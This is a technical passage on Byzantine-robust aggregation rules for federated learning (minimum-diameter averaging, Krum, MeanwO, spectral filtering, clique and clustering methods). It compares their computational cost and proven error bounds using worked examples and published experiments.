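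Some objectives are easy to optimise exactly, such as the gap between the closest members of the kept and dropped groups. Single linkage, a standard clustering method, finds the split that maximises this gap. It starts with every update as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the closest members. Before each merge, the server checks whether some of the clusters add up to exactly f updates. The last time the check succeeds, separating those clusters from the rest gives the largest gap. There are only n − 1 merges, and each check is quick because the cluster sizes are whole numbers no larger than n.

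In the near case of the seven-client example, F and G merge immediately and A through E merge at a distance of 1.41. The two clusters are 2.24 apart, so the server drops exactly the two attackers, F and G. In the inside case, F and G merge with B and D at a distance of 1.12. The largest gap then comes from dropping two of A, C and E. Both attackers stay in, so the method, though fast, gives little protection.

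Another way to avoid exact search is to stop looking for the best group. In robust mean estimation, a problem from statistics, an adversary controls a fraction ε of the points, and the rest are random samples from one distribution. The algorithm only has to output a point near the distribution's mean, not find a particular group. If the distribution's spread is at most 1 in every direction, polynomial-time algorithms achieve an error proportional to √ε, regardless of the dimension. No algorithm, however slow, can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

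*How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* (Hopkins and Li, 2019) examines whether fast algorithms can do better when the benign data are better behaved. A common assumption is a bound on the p-th moment, which limits how often a sample lands far from the mean in any direction. Under this assumption, an exponential-time algorithm achieves an error proportional to ε^(1 − 1/p), but no known polynomial-time algorithm gets below √ε from this assumption alone. With 1% bad points (ε = 0.01) and p = 4, these errors are about 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

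Hopkins and Li tie the difficulty to the small-set expansion problem, which asks whether a graph contains a small set of vertices with few edges leaving it. The small-set expansion hypothesis holds that this is NP-hard to decide, even approximately. If the current type of algorithm could achieve an error clearly below √ε under bounded moments, the hypothesis would be false. To rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, Hopkins and Li need a stronger, nonstandard version of the hypothesis and the class of resilient distributions, whose mean barely moves when one discards any small part of them.

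This evidence is weaker than an NP-hardness proof because it rests on unproven hypotheses. It also doesn't apply to every distribution. For Gaussian data, polynomial-time algorithms reach an error of about ε × log(1/ε).

The positive results apply only partly to federated learning because they assume that all benign points come from one distribution and that the number of points grows with the dimension. In a federated round, clients have different data and there are far fewer updates than parameters. The results do show that finding a good average can be easier than finding the best group.

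### The model size counts only once

The exponential factor is the number of groups, and the size of the model need not multiply it. The server can first compute the inner product of every two updates, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It stores the results in an n-by-n table G, in which G_ij belongs to clients i and j. The squared distances follow directly:

‖x_i − x_j‖² = G_ii + G_jj − 2 × G_ij

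Filling the table takes about n² × d steps for n clients and a model with d parameters. For 35 clients and the 1,663,370-parameter image network of McMahan and colleagues, that is about two billion steps, or a second or so on one processor core. The search then uses only the 35 × 35 table, so a model a thousand times larger would not slow it down.

The diameter and variance of a group depend only on the distances between its members, so the server can compute both from the table of pairwise distances. It can also find the smallest enclosing ball this way, because it can rotate the n updates into n − 1 dimensions without changing the distances between them.

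For SMEA, the server can compute the largest eigenvalue of a group's covariance matrix from the table G, without building the d × d matrix itself. This avoids the d³ factor in the complexity that Allouah and colleagues state, which is about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ for a single group with the same image network. For a group S, the server takes the rows and columns of G for the clients in S, subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, adds back the overall mean, and divides everything by n − f. The largest eigenvalue of this small matrix equals that of the covariance matrix.

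With 20 clients and f = 4, the matrix has 16 rows, and computing its eigenvalues takes a few thousand operations. Doing this for all 4,845 groups takes tens of millions of operations, or a fraction of a second. With 25 clients and f = 9, the total is around ten billion operations, which takes a few seconds. With 35 clients and f = 14, it is about 2 × 10¹³, which takes hours on a single core.

### Finding the smallest diameter without listing every group

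For MDA, the server does not have to go through the groups. To test whether some n − f updates have a diameter of at most t, it marks every pair of updates more than t apart as a far pair. No acceptable group can contain both members of a far pair, so the server must drop at least one update from each.

The search picks any far pair and splits into two branches, dropping a different one of the two clients in each. Each branch then repeats this on the remaining updates. A branch succeeds when no far pairs remain and fails when it has dropped f clients and a far pair still remains. Since each branch makes at most f decisions, the search has at most 2^(f + 1) steps. This is the bounded search tree algorithm for the vertex cover problem.

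The best t is one of the distances in the table, so the server can find it by bisection. With 100 clients there are 4,950 distances, so 13 tests are enough. For f = 20, those tests take at most 27 million steps in total. Even if every step scanned all the distances to find a far pair, the search would take a little over two minutes at a billion lookups per second, compared with 54 million years to check every group. With 35 clients and f = 14, the search takes about 0.2 seconds, compared with eight minutes to check every group.

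The number of groups, which Yi and colleagues use in their running time for MDA, is therefore a loose upper bound on the work. The search still takes exponential time, consistent with NP-hardness, but only in f. Each additional attacker the server prepares for doubles the time. With 100 clients and f = 40, the same calculation gives more than four years.

The trick works only for the diameter. A group's diameter is too large exactly when the group contains a forbidden pair, so at least one client in that pair must be removed. A group's variance can be large even when no two of its clients are especially far apart.

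### Branch and bound for the smallest ball

To minimize the radius, a server can use branch and bound, which builds groups step by step and abandons a partial group once it cannot beat the best complete group found so far. *A branch-and-bound algorithm for the minimum radius k-enclosing ball problem* (Cavaleiro and Alizadeh, 2018) describes a version for points in any number of dimensions.

Their algorithm arranges the possible groups as a tree. The root is the empty group, and each step down adds one point, so each path from the root to the lowest level gives one complete group. At every node, the algorithm computes the smallest ball containing the points chosen so far. Adding points never shrinks this ball, so if its radius already matches or exceeds that of the best complete solution, the algorithm discards the node and everything below it. Otherwise, if the ball covers enough other points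 to complete the group, it becomes the new best solution before the search reaches the lowest level.

The near case of the seven-client example shows how much computation this can save. Suppose the server starts with the group B, D, E, F and G, which has a radius of 1.5. Clients A and F are 4.12 apart, so any ball containing both has a radius of at least 2.06, which is more than 1.5. The same is true of A and G, C and F, and C and G. Of the 21 groups, 19 contain at least one of these pairs, so the server can discard them without computing their radii. Only the starting group and the group A to E remain, and A to E has the smaller radius, 1.41.

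The order of the points determines how early such cuts happen. The tree is lopsided because listing each group only once leaves some branches with many more groups than others. Cavaleiro and Alizadeh sort the candidates at each node by their distance from the centre of the current ball and place the most distant one at the top of the largest branch. That point is likely to push the radius over the limit, which lets the algorithm remove the whole branch at once. The algorithm explores the smallest branches first, because they hold the nearest points and tend to yield good solutions early. This order also keeps memory use low, since the list of unexplored nodes never exceeds the number of points to leave out.

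A good starting solution also helps. One method finds the smallest ball around all the points, takes the required number of points closest to its centre and computes their smallest ball. Another repeatedly removes a point from the surface of the current ball. When the algorithm adds a point to a group, it starts from the group's current ball, so it needs only one or two corrections at most nodes. It can often reject a point before computing the new ball, because the new radius must be at least half the distance from that point to any point already in the group.

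Cavaleiro and Alizadeh tested the method in MATLAB on an ordinary PC, using artificial data.

| Points | Dimensions | Type of data | Points left out | Nodes explored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | normal distribution | 10 | 1,315 | 1.5 seconds |
| 100 | 10 | uniform in a ball | 10 | 32,722 | 48 seconds |
| 100 | 10 | uniform in a ball | 45 | 2,775,139 | 45 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 | normal distribution | 10 | 3,929 | 10 seconds |
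| 1,000 | 10 | normal distribution | 100 | 450,714,331 | 6.7 days |
| 10,000 | 10 | ball with 100 added outliers | 100 | 43,012 | 7.7 minutes |
| 10,000 | 100 | ball with 50 added outliers | 50 | 814 | 47 seconds |

There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to leave 10 points out of 100, so examining 1,315 nodes takes far less work than checking every subset. Gurobi, a commercial general-purpose optimiser, was slower on every 100-point problem in the comparison and solved none of the 1,000-point problems within 100,000 seconds.

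The arrangement of the points affected the running time more than their number did. The search is quick when the points to leave out lie clearly apart from the rest, as the added outliers did. It is slow when many groups have almost the same radius, because the algorithm must follow each one nearly to the end to prove that none is better. More dimensions also slow the search. With 1,000 normally distributed points, leaving out 100 took about 31 seconds in two dimensions and 6.7 days in ten.

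Model updates are likely to resemble the slow cases. If benign updates differ mainly by independent noise in many parameters, they are all about equally far from one another, and many groups have nearly equal radii. An attacker who keeps malicious updates close to the benign ones creates more near-ties, and one who only wants to delay the server could create them deliberately. Cavaleiro and Alizadeh did not test updates from a training run, so their times do not predict how long the search would take in a federated round.

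A server with a deadline can still stop the search early, keep the best group so far, and calculate a limit on how far that group is from optimal. The radius of any group of m members is at least half the m(m − 1)/2-th smallest distance in the whole table. In the near case, m is 5 and the tenth smallest distance is 2.24, so no group of five can have a radius below 1.12. If the server had found the group A to E, its radius of 1.41 would be at most 27% above the best possible. The gap can remain wide for a long time, though. In the two-dimensional tests with exponentially distributed points, the algorithm found the best ball only after visiting more than 90% of the nodes it explored in total.

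### Exact search with ten clients

Federated training among a few organisations, such as hospitals or banks, has rounds small enough for a complete search. Ten clients with f = 2 give 45 groups, so the search is a negligible part of a round whichever score is used. A complete search is also feasible in large rounds when the server prepares for only two or three attackers, since 100 clients with f = 3 give 161,700 groups.

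Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues ran MDA in this setting in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025). They trained image classifiers with ten clients, one or two of which carried out a sign-flipping attack. The data were split among the clients evenly, mildly unevenly, or extremely unevenly, and in the extreme case each client held at most two of the ten image classes.

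With one attacker and data spread evenly or slightly unevenly across clients, MDA exceeded 91% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR10, a harder set of colour photographs, it passed 67%, while Krum reached 55% and Multi-Krum, which averages several of Krum's best candidates, reached 64%. Krum was proposed as an alternative that needs less computation than searching for the smallest diameter, and the gap between it and MDA shows how much accuracy it lost in exchange.

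With two attackers and extremely uneven data, MDA failed to converge on MNIST. Krum and Multi-Krum converged, but to only 30% and 39% accuracy. Cambus and colleagues also tried a variant that selects the same smallest-diameter group as MDA but takes its geometric median instead of its average. It was unstable but reached the highest accuracy of all the rules. The server found the tightest group in every round, so MDA failed because of its score and its averaging, and more computing power would not have prevented the failure.

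The same rule did worse without a central server, when the clients exchanged gradients with each other and each ran the search itself. They repeated the exchange several times per round to bring their results closer together. With one attacker and only mildly uneven data, MDA did not converge, while the geometric-median variant reached 77.8%. Cambus and colleagues found that after round 100 some clients had learned well and others had not.

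What exact search secures in these small rounds is a worst-case bound. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) proves one for MDA in terms of the smallest ball that contains all the benign updates. If R is its radius, the output lies within

(1 + 2f/(n − f)) × R

of its centre. The tightest group has a diameter of at most 2R, because the benign group does. Its benign members lie within R of the centre. Each malicious member lies within 2R of some benign member, and so within 3R of the centre. Averaging over at most f malicious members and at least n − 2f benign ones gives the bound. For ten clients, the factor is 1.22 with one attacker and 1.5 with two. Extremely uneven data make R itself large, and the bound then permits an output far from the benign average even though the factor is small.

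## Fast approximations with proven error bounds

When an exact search would take too much computation, a server can look for a group that is provably almost as tight as the best one. The simplest method builds one group around each of the n updates and examines only those groups. Yi and colleagues analysed two such rules, which they named CenterwO and MeanwO ("wO" stands for "with outliers").

### One candidate group per update

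Both rules follow the same steps.

1. For each update x_i, the server finds the n − f updates closest to it, counting x_i itself.
2. It scores this group. CenterwO uses the largest distance from x_i to any member, and MeanwO uses the sum of the squared distances from x_i to the members.
3. It takes the group with the lowest score and returns that group's average.

A group's medoid is the update at its centre. An exact search can place the centre anywhere in space, but these rules try only the n updates. This makes them fast, and their result is at most a factor of 2 worse than the exact one.

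For the radius, suppose the smallest ball that covers n − f updates has centre c and radius r. Every update in this ball is within r of c, so by the triangle inequality any two of them are within 2r of each other. For any update x_i in the ball, the n − f updates closest to x_i are therefore all within 2r of it. CenterwO tries every update, so its best score is at most 2r.

For the variance, let S be the group with the smallest total squared distance from its own average. Each member of S also has a total squared distance to the other members, and the mean of these totals is exactly twice the group's total squared distance from its average. At least one member therefore has a total no larger than this mean. MeanwO considers this member as a centre, and the total for its n − f nearest updates is no larger. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* applies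 the same averaging argument to Krum and shows that it still works if the server overestimates the number of attackers.

Computing the distances between updates takes most of the time, about n² × d steps. For 100 clients and the 1,663,370-parameter network used earlier, that is about 17 billion steps, or several seconds on one processor core. Sorting the distances adds almost no time. Unlike the branching search for the smallest diameter, these rules take no longer when f is larger.

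Yi and colleagues cite two even faster methods for the radius. One comes within a constant factor of the best radius in time proportional to n × d. The other processes updates as they arrive and stores only about f of them. They used the simpler n² × d version in their experiments.

### What giving up exactness costs

The factor of 2 carries over into the guarantees through the overlap argument used for the exact rules. For CenterwO, the kept group lies in a ball with at most twice the radius of the benign group, so the ball's radius is at most √2 times the benign diameter. Any two members of the kept group are therefore at most 2√2 benign diameters apart. Adding one diameter for the benign group gives a factor of 1 + 2√2, or about 3.83, compared with 2.41 for the exact radius rule.

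The error bound for MeanwO comes from adding the squared distances inside the kept group to those inside the benign group. This sum is at most twice the benign group's total with an exact search and at most three times that total with MeanwO, so the coefficient in the bound rises from 4 to 6.

| Rule | Proven coefficient | n = 7, f = 2 | n = 100, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest diameter, exact (MDA) | λ = 2f/(n − f) | 0.80 | 0.11 |
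| Smallest radius, exact | λ = 2.41f/(n − f) | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| CenterwO | λ = 3.83f/(n − f) | 1.53 | 0.20 |
| Smallest variance, exact | κ = 4f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 4.44 | 0.23 |
| MeanwO | κ = 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 6.67 | 0.35 |

Of the two, CenterwO is the better choice for λ and MeanwO for κ. With 100 clients and five attackers, CenterwO's proven κ is 2.46, seven times MeanwO's, because CenterwO's formula contains f². Yi and colleagues remark that CenterwO matches the lower limit on κ up to a constant, but their formulas show that MeanwO does instead.

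The actual loss in κ may be smaller than the table suggests. Bareilles and colleagues constructed a list of one-parameter updates against Multi-Krum that works equally well against an exact search. In this list, f clients send −1, n − 2f send 0, and f send slightly less than 1. The exact smallest-variance rule selects the zeros and the positive values, and outputs about f/(n − f). If the benign clients sent 0 and −1, the correct output was −f/(n − f), so the squared error is about 4f/(n − 2f) times the benign variance.

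MeanwO makes the same choice whenever n exceeds 3f. With 100 clients and five attackers, the true κ is therefore between 0.22 and 0.23 for the exact rule and between 0.22 and 0.35 for MeanwO. An exact search can improve the worst case by a factor of at most 1.6 and may not improve it at all.

Published accuracy figures are weaker evidence about the medoid rules alone. Yi and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten characters with 14 malicious clients out of 35. Their methods kept at least 61% accuracy under each of six attacks, while Krum fell to 1% under one of them. But their methods also had the clients vote between two candidate models, and the vote may account for part of the advantage.

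### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum (Blanchard et al., 2017) is an earlier method related to MeanwO. It scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the update with the lowest score.

The original analysis requires n ≥ 2f + 3. Up to f of an update's n − f − 2 neighbours may be malicious, which leaves at least n − 2f − 2 benign ones. The condition makes that number at least one, so attackers alone can never determine a score. The seven-client example, with f = 2, only just meets the condition.

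Bareilles and colleagues count the n − f nearest updates instead, including the update itself, and their analysis requires only n > 2f. With this count, Krum's score is MeanwO's score divided by n − f, so both rules pick the same medoid. Krum returns that medoid, while MeanwO returns the average of the group around it. Krum takes little computation compared with an exact search, but it needs the same distance table as MeanwO and skips only the final averaging.

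That small saving comes with a large loss of accuracy, because one update carries all of its client's individual noise. In the earlier example with 25 clients and independent noise in every parameter, each benign update lies about 1,290 from the common centre, while the average of the 16 benign updates lies only about 320 from it. Krum misses this improvement even when nobody attacks.

The same weakness appears in the bounds, which Bareilles and colleagues tightened in 2026. Krum's κ is at most

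5.83 × (n − f)/(n − 2f)

where the previous factor was 6. For an even number of clients, it is also at least (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2). The lower bound comes from a list in which slightly fewer than half of the clients send 1 and the rest send 0. The benign average may then be close to 1/2, and no single update is near it. With 100 clients and five attackers, κ lies between 1.07 and 6.15. Adding more clients does not push it below about 1.

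Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, usually with m = n − f. Its group can differ from MeanwO's, because each update qualifies through its own neighbourhood and need not be close to the best medoid. Practitioners have long preferred it to Krum, but Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that it is robust. For m = n − f, they showed that κ is at most

(n − f)/(n − 2f) × (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))²

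With few attackers, their bound starts to improve on Krum's once the server averages more than about 17% of the updates.

| Rule | n = 7, f = 2: lower / upper bound on κ | n = 100, f = 5: lower / upper bound on κ |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.50 / 9.71 | 1.07 / 6.15 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 2.67 / 7.13 | 0.22 / 1.92 |
| MeanwO | 2.67 / 6.67 | 0.22 / 0.35 |

The upper bound for Multi-Krum is loose when attackers are rare. With f = 0, Multi-Krum is the plain average and makes no error, but its bound gives κ = 1. Until someone proves a better bound, MeanwO has the stronger guarantee for the same amount of computation when attackers make up less than about 30% of the clients. Above that share, Multi-Krum has the stronger guarantee, because MeanwO's bound grows with the square of 1/(n − 2f), while the Krum bounds grow in proportion to 1/(n − 2f).

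### Filtering one direction at a time

The medoid rules measure distance over all parameters together, so they share the variance's weakness in large models. MeanwO's bound on the top-eigenvalue coefficient ξ is its κ times the smaller of n − f and d. With 100 clients and five attackers, a κ of 0.35 gives a bound of about 33. SMEA avoids this factor but must compute an eigenvalue for every possible group of clients.

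Spectral filtering avoids it without searching through groups. Like SMEA, it relies on the extra variance that colluding attackers add along the direction they push. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most, removes or down-weights the updates furthest out along it, and repeats.

The method comes from robust statistics, and researchers applied it to distributed training early. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes that iterative filtering tolerates a constant fraction of malicious machines even as the number of parameters grows, unlike simpler rules such as the median and the trimmed mean. Its guarantee holds when up to a quarter of the machines are malicious.

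Earlier filters needed a stopping criterion. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) describes a randomised version that needs an upper bound on the spread of the benign updates. This version estimates the bound from separate clean samples, which a federated server usually doesn't have.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) removed this requirement with the covariance-bound-agnostic filter (CAF), which needs only f. Every update starts with a weight of 1, and each pass has four steps.

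1. The server computes the weighted average of the updates, the direction v in which they vary most around it, and the variance in that direction.
2. If this variance is the smallest so far, the server remembers the average.
3. For each update, it computes τ_i, the squared distance from the average along v.
4. It multiplies each weight by 1 − τ_i/(largest τ), so the update furthest out drops to zero.

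The server stops when the total weight falls below n − 2f and returns the average it saved rather than the last one, because the filter may have removed many benign updates by then.

The proof compares the weight lost by the benign group S with the weight lost by the f other updates. As long as the largest variance exceeds

2n(n − f)/(n − 2f)² × top eigenvalue(S)

most of it must come from outside S, so S loses no more weight than the others do. The others have only f to lose, so the total weight cannot fall below n − 2f and the loop cannot end. But every pass sets at least one weight to zero, so it has to end. At some pass, therefore, the variance was below the threshold. The remembered average is at least as tight as the one from that pass, and an overlap argument then bounds its error:

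‖output − avg(S)‖² ≤ 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² × top eigenvalue(S)

The constant is the same as MeanwO's, but it multiplies the top eigenvalue instead of the whole variance. SMEA's constant has a 4 in place of the 6. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) estimates that the stronger, eigenvalue-based guarantee can improve training bounds by a factor of up to √d over the variance-based one.

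CAF needs at most 2f + 1 passes. If the server builds the full covariance matrix, the running time is proportional to f(nd² + d³), which is too slow for a model with millions of parameters. Allouah and colleagues instead approximate the direction v by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the updates, which reduces the time to fnd log d. A server can also run CAF from the table of inner products that speeds up SMEA, because v is always a combination of the updates. This way, it reads the full updates only twice, once to fill the table and once to form the final average.

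The 25-client example shows the advantage in a large model. Nine attackers send identical copies at distance 1,290 from the centre. Krum returns one of the copies and is off by 1,290, while MeanwO keeps all nine and is off by about 725. In CAF's first pass, the variance along the attackers' direction is almost six times the variance in any direction of benign noise. Because the nine copies are equally far out, their weights all drop to zero, while each benign update keeps a weight of about 0.68. The average in the second pass is almost exactly the benign average.

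Allouah and colleagues tested CAF in training where the server's updates carried random noise to protect privacy. With five malicious clients out of 15 on handwritten digits, CAF reached about 90% accuracy when the attackers trained on wrong labels, the same as training without attackers. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median reached little more than 50% at best. Under sign flipping, CAF came close to 80%. Multi-Krum matched CAF on clothing images with wrong labels but did much worse in the other settings. The comparison did not include SMEA or MeanwO, and privacy noise in every parameter is the condition that favours CAF most.

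### Error relative to the possible averages

The coefficients λ, κ and ξ measure the error relative to the spread of the benign updates. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) measures it relative to the server's uncertainty about the benign average. Any group of n − f updates could be the benign one, so the paper defines this uncertainty as the radius of the smallest ball that contains the averages of all such groups. A rule is an α-approximation if the distance between its output and the benign average is never more than α times that radius. The paper assumes that fewer than a third of the clients are malicious.

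MDA is a 2-approximation because its output and the benign average both lie in the ball, so they are at most two radii apart. The same proof covers CenterwO, MeanwO and Multi-Krum with m = n − f, because they also average n − f updates. No rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 if it must also return the benign clients' common value whenever they all agree.

In the inside case of the seven-client example, the ball has centre (1.5, 1) and radius 0.5. The exact rules output (2, 1), which is 1.0, or exactly two radii, from the benign average.

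Returning the centre of the ball achieves the best possible ratio, 1, but is unsafe. If F and G both sent (300, 1), the centre would move to (61, 1), an error of 60. The ratio would still be 1 because the attackers would also have enlarged the ball. For the same reason, the 2-approximation holds for the rule that maximises the gap between kept and dropped updates, even though attackers can push its output arbitrarily far. A good ratio is therefore useful only alongside another guarantee, such as λ or κ. The centre rule also trained slowly in the experiments of Cambus and colleagues, where it took 40,000 rounds to pass 77% accuracy on handwritten digits, even without attackers.

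Restricting the output to a safe region can make the ratio worse. Some rules keep each parameter within the range of the benign values for that parameter. Cambus and colleagues proved that the best ratio for such a rule is at least

√(½ × min(⌊(n − f)/f⌋, d))

and that existing algorithms achieve 2√min(n, d). For 100 clients and five attackers, these bounds are 3.1 and 20. Requiring the output to be a weighted average of benign updates is worse still. The best ratio is then about 2d, and the server needs more than (d + 1) × f clients, or over 1.6 million for the small image network with a single attacker.

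CenterwO may keep a group of updates twice as wide as MDA's, which loosens the earlier bound on the output's distance from the centre of the smallest ball around the benign updates. The factor on the ball's radius rises from 1 + 2f/(n − f) to 1 + 4f/(n − f), or from 1.5 to 2 for ten clients and two attackers. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* gives a rule with the best possible factor, which stays below √2 for any minority of attackers. This rule must satisfy a condition on every group of n − f updates, so it still needs a slow search.

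### The seven clients under the fast rules

In the near case, with the attackers at (4, 1), client E is at the centre of the benign group. Its five nearest updates are A to E, and their squared distances from E add up to 8. The same sum is 15 for the next best medoids, B and D, and 19 for the attackers. MeanwO and CenterwO both average A to E and make no error. Krum returns E, which happens to equal the benign average.

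In the inside case, with the attackers at (2.5, 1), F's nearest updates are G, B, D and E, with a total of

0 + 1.25 + 1.25 + 2.25 = 4.75

E still scores 8. MeanwO keeps both attackers and returns (2, 1), as the exact rules do. Krum returns an attacker's update, with an error of 1.5.

CenterwO does better than the exact radius rule here, by luck. The tightest ball is centred at (2, 1), where there is no update. The radius is 1.5 with F as the medoid and 1.41 with E, so CenterwO picks the benign group. The attackers could have prevented this by moving slightly closer, to (2.4, 1).

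| Rule | Near case: output | Near case: error | Inside case: output | Inside case: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.86, 1) | 0.86 | (1.43, 1) | 0.43 |
| Exact search, any tightness score | (1, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | 1.0 |
| CenterwO | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| MeanwO | (1, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | (1, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | 1.0 |
| Krum | (1, 1) | 0 | (2.5, 1) | 1.5 |
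| CAF | (1.45, 1) | 0.45 | (1.86, 1) | 0.86 |

CAF makes an error even in the near case. The attackers pull the first average to the right, so A and C look extreme too. The first pass removes F and G but also cuts the weights of A and C to 0.25, so the second average shifts towards B and D. With two parameters, the top eigenvalue is never much smaller than the variance, so CAF gains little to offset this error.

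Needing a medoid near the centre can help or hurt the benign clients. In the seven-client example it helps, because E is near the centre. Two attackers who both send (x, 1) can stay in MeanwO's group only up to x = 3, which limits the error to 1.2, compared with 1.51 under the exact variance search. In the 25-client example, no benign update is near the centre. The benign group's score is therefore double its true squared distance, 30d instead of 15d, while the attackers' group rises only from 10.5d to 14d. Attackers sending identical copies can shift MeanwO's output by up to about 1,315, compared with 1,060 for the exact search.

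## Clustering when the number of attackers is unknown

The exact rules and their fast substitutes all need the limit f, which the server usually has to guess. Guessing too low does far more harm than guessing too high.

### What a wrong guess costs

If the server prepares for g attackers but there are actually f > g, it averages n − g updates when only n − f clients are benign, so every group of that size contains at least f − g attackers. In the seven-client example, a server that prepares for one attacker keeps six updates. If F and G both send (1000, 1), the tightest group of six is A to E plus one attacker, and its average is off by 166.5. The error grows without limit as F and G move further out.

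*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves a general version. For every g, there is a rule whose κ is finite against g attackers but not against more. One such rule is the trimmed mean, which discards the g largest and g smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. If g is smaller than the true number of attackers, training can diverge from any starting point with any constant step size.

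Overestimating the number of attackers does limited harm. The same paper gives a rule whose κ is within a constant factor of g/(n − f − g), the lower limit for a server that prepares for too many attackers. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − g nearest neighbours, then applies Krum, which gives a κ of at most 84g/(n − f − g). The factor of 84 is too large for the bound to be informative about a particular round, but the bound shows that g/(n − f − g) is the best achievable κ up to a constant factor.

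The limit also applies to training. On some problems, the average squared length of the benign gradient cannot fall below g/(n − f − g) times G², where G² bounds the variance of the benign clients' gradients. With n = 16 clients and f = 4 attackers, the factor multiplying G² is 0.5 if the server prepares for g = 4 attackers and 1.4 if it prepares for g = 7.

The paper's experiments used 16 clients, a trimmed mean and CIFAR-10 photographs. The attackers sent random vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 10.

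| Server prepares for | No attackers, mildly uneven data | No attackers, very uneven data | Four attackers, mildly uneven data | Four attackers, very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8 | 65.6 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 76.8 | 51.9 | 24.0 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 48.5 | 74.2 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 76.9 | 47.3 | 73.5 | 49.8 |
| 7 | 75.0 | 43.4 | 72.5 | 43.7 |

With four attackers and mildly uneven data, preparing for one attacker too few lost 50 points, while preparing for three too many lost less than two. But overestimating the number of attackers does little harm only when clients hold similar data. On very uneven data, preparing for seven attackers when there were none lost 22 points.

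The correct f also changes from round to round. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *G2uardFL*, point out that a server that samples clients at random may draw no malicious clients in one round and many in the next. A fixed g has to be set for the worst round, so the server discards benign updates in rounds with fewer attackers. Clustering methods instead choose how many updates to keep based on how the updates are arranged.

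### The largest clique

Sniper, introduced by Cao, Lin and colleagues in *Understanding Distributed Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, is an early method of this kind. The server links every two updates that are closer than a threshold, looks for the largest clique (the largest group in which every update is linked to every other), and averages only that group. The method relies on the observation, reported in the survey *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023), that honest models and attackers' models fall in different cliques. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the attack success rate fell to around 2% even when a third of the participants were attackers.

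Sniper reverses minimum diameter averaging (MDA) by fixing the diameter and looking for the largest set of updates within it. This requires finding the largest clique, the NP-hard problem used to show that MDA is hard, so Sniper does not avoid that computational difficulty.

The branching search for MDA works here too. The server can first look for a solution that drops no clients, then one, then two, and so on, so it does not need to know f. If the largest clique leaves out k clients, the search takes on the order of 2^k steps, which is about a million for k = 20 and a trillion for k = 40.

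The server still has to guess a threshold in place of f. The near case of the seven-client example, with both attackers at (4, 1), shows how much the result depends on that threshold.

| Threshold | Largest clique | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | a tie between four benign groups of three, such as A, B, E | (1, 0.33) for A, B, E | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | B, D, F, G | (3, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2.9 | A, B, C, D, E | (1, 1) | 0 |
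| 3.1 | a tie between A to E and B, D, E, F, G | (1, 1) or (2.6, 1) | 0 or 1.6 |
| 4.2 | all seven | (1.86, 1) | 0.86 |

At a threshold of 2.5, benign clients on opposite corners of the square are no longer joined, because they are 2.83 apart. The attackers are 2.24 from B and D and form a clique of four with them. The resulting average is more than twice as far from the benign average as it would be without filtering. At thresholds from 2.83 up to 3.00, the five benign clients form the single largest clique. At 3.00, E joins the attackers' clique, and the two cliques tie.

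The safe window is therefore only 0.17 wide, and the server has no way to locate it. The window also shifts during training as benign updates get shorter. Raising the threshold until the largest clique contains a majority of the clients would not solve this in the example, because the search would stop at 2.24 with B, D, F and G. In the inside case, with the attackers at (2.5, 1), both belong to the largest clique at every threshold.

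*Securing Federated Learning from Distributed Backdoor Attacks via Maximal Clique* (Ranjan et al., 2025) combines cliques with clipping, which shortens overly long updates, and with reputation scores from earlier rounds. A clique is maximal if no other client can be added to it, though it need not be the largest. The server can build one in a single pass by starting with one client and adding each client that is connected to all those already in the group.

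This avoids the exponential search, but the result depends on the starting point. In the near case with a threshold of 2.9, starting from A and adding clients in alphabetical order gives the five benign clients, while starting from F gives B, D, F and G. Removing that dependence requires outside information, such as a client's record. Ranjan et al. simulated several backdoor attacks on three benchmark datasets and reported a lower attack success rate than earlier defences, with a negligible loss in overall performance.

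### Splitting the clients in two

Clustered federated learning needs neither f nor a threshold. It was designed for clients whose data need different models, and Sattler, Müller and colleagues (2020) applied it to malicious clients in *On the Byzantine Robustness of Clustered Federated Learning*. The server compares the directions of client updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular updates and −1 for opposite ones. It splits the clients into two groups to minimize the highest similarity between clients in different groups, then treats the larger group as benign.

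The best split is quick to find because it is the single-linkage split from the discussion of exact search, with angles in place of distances and no condition on the group sizes. The server can build a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all clients with the smallest total angle, and cut the link with the largest angle.

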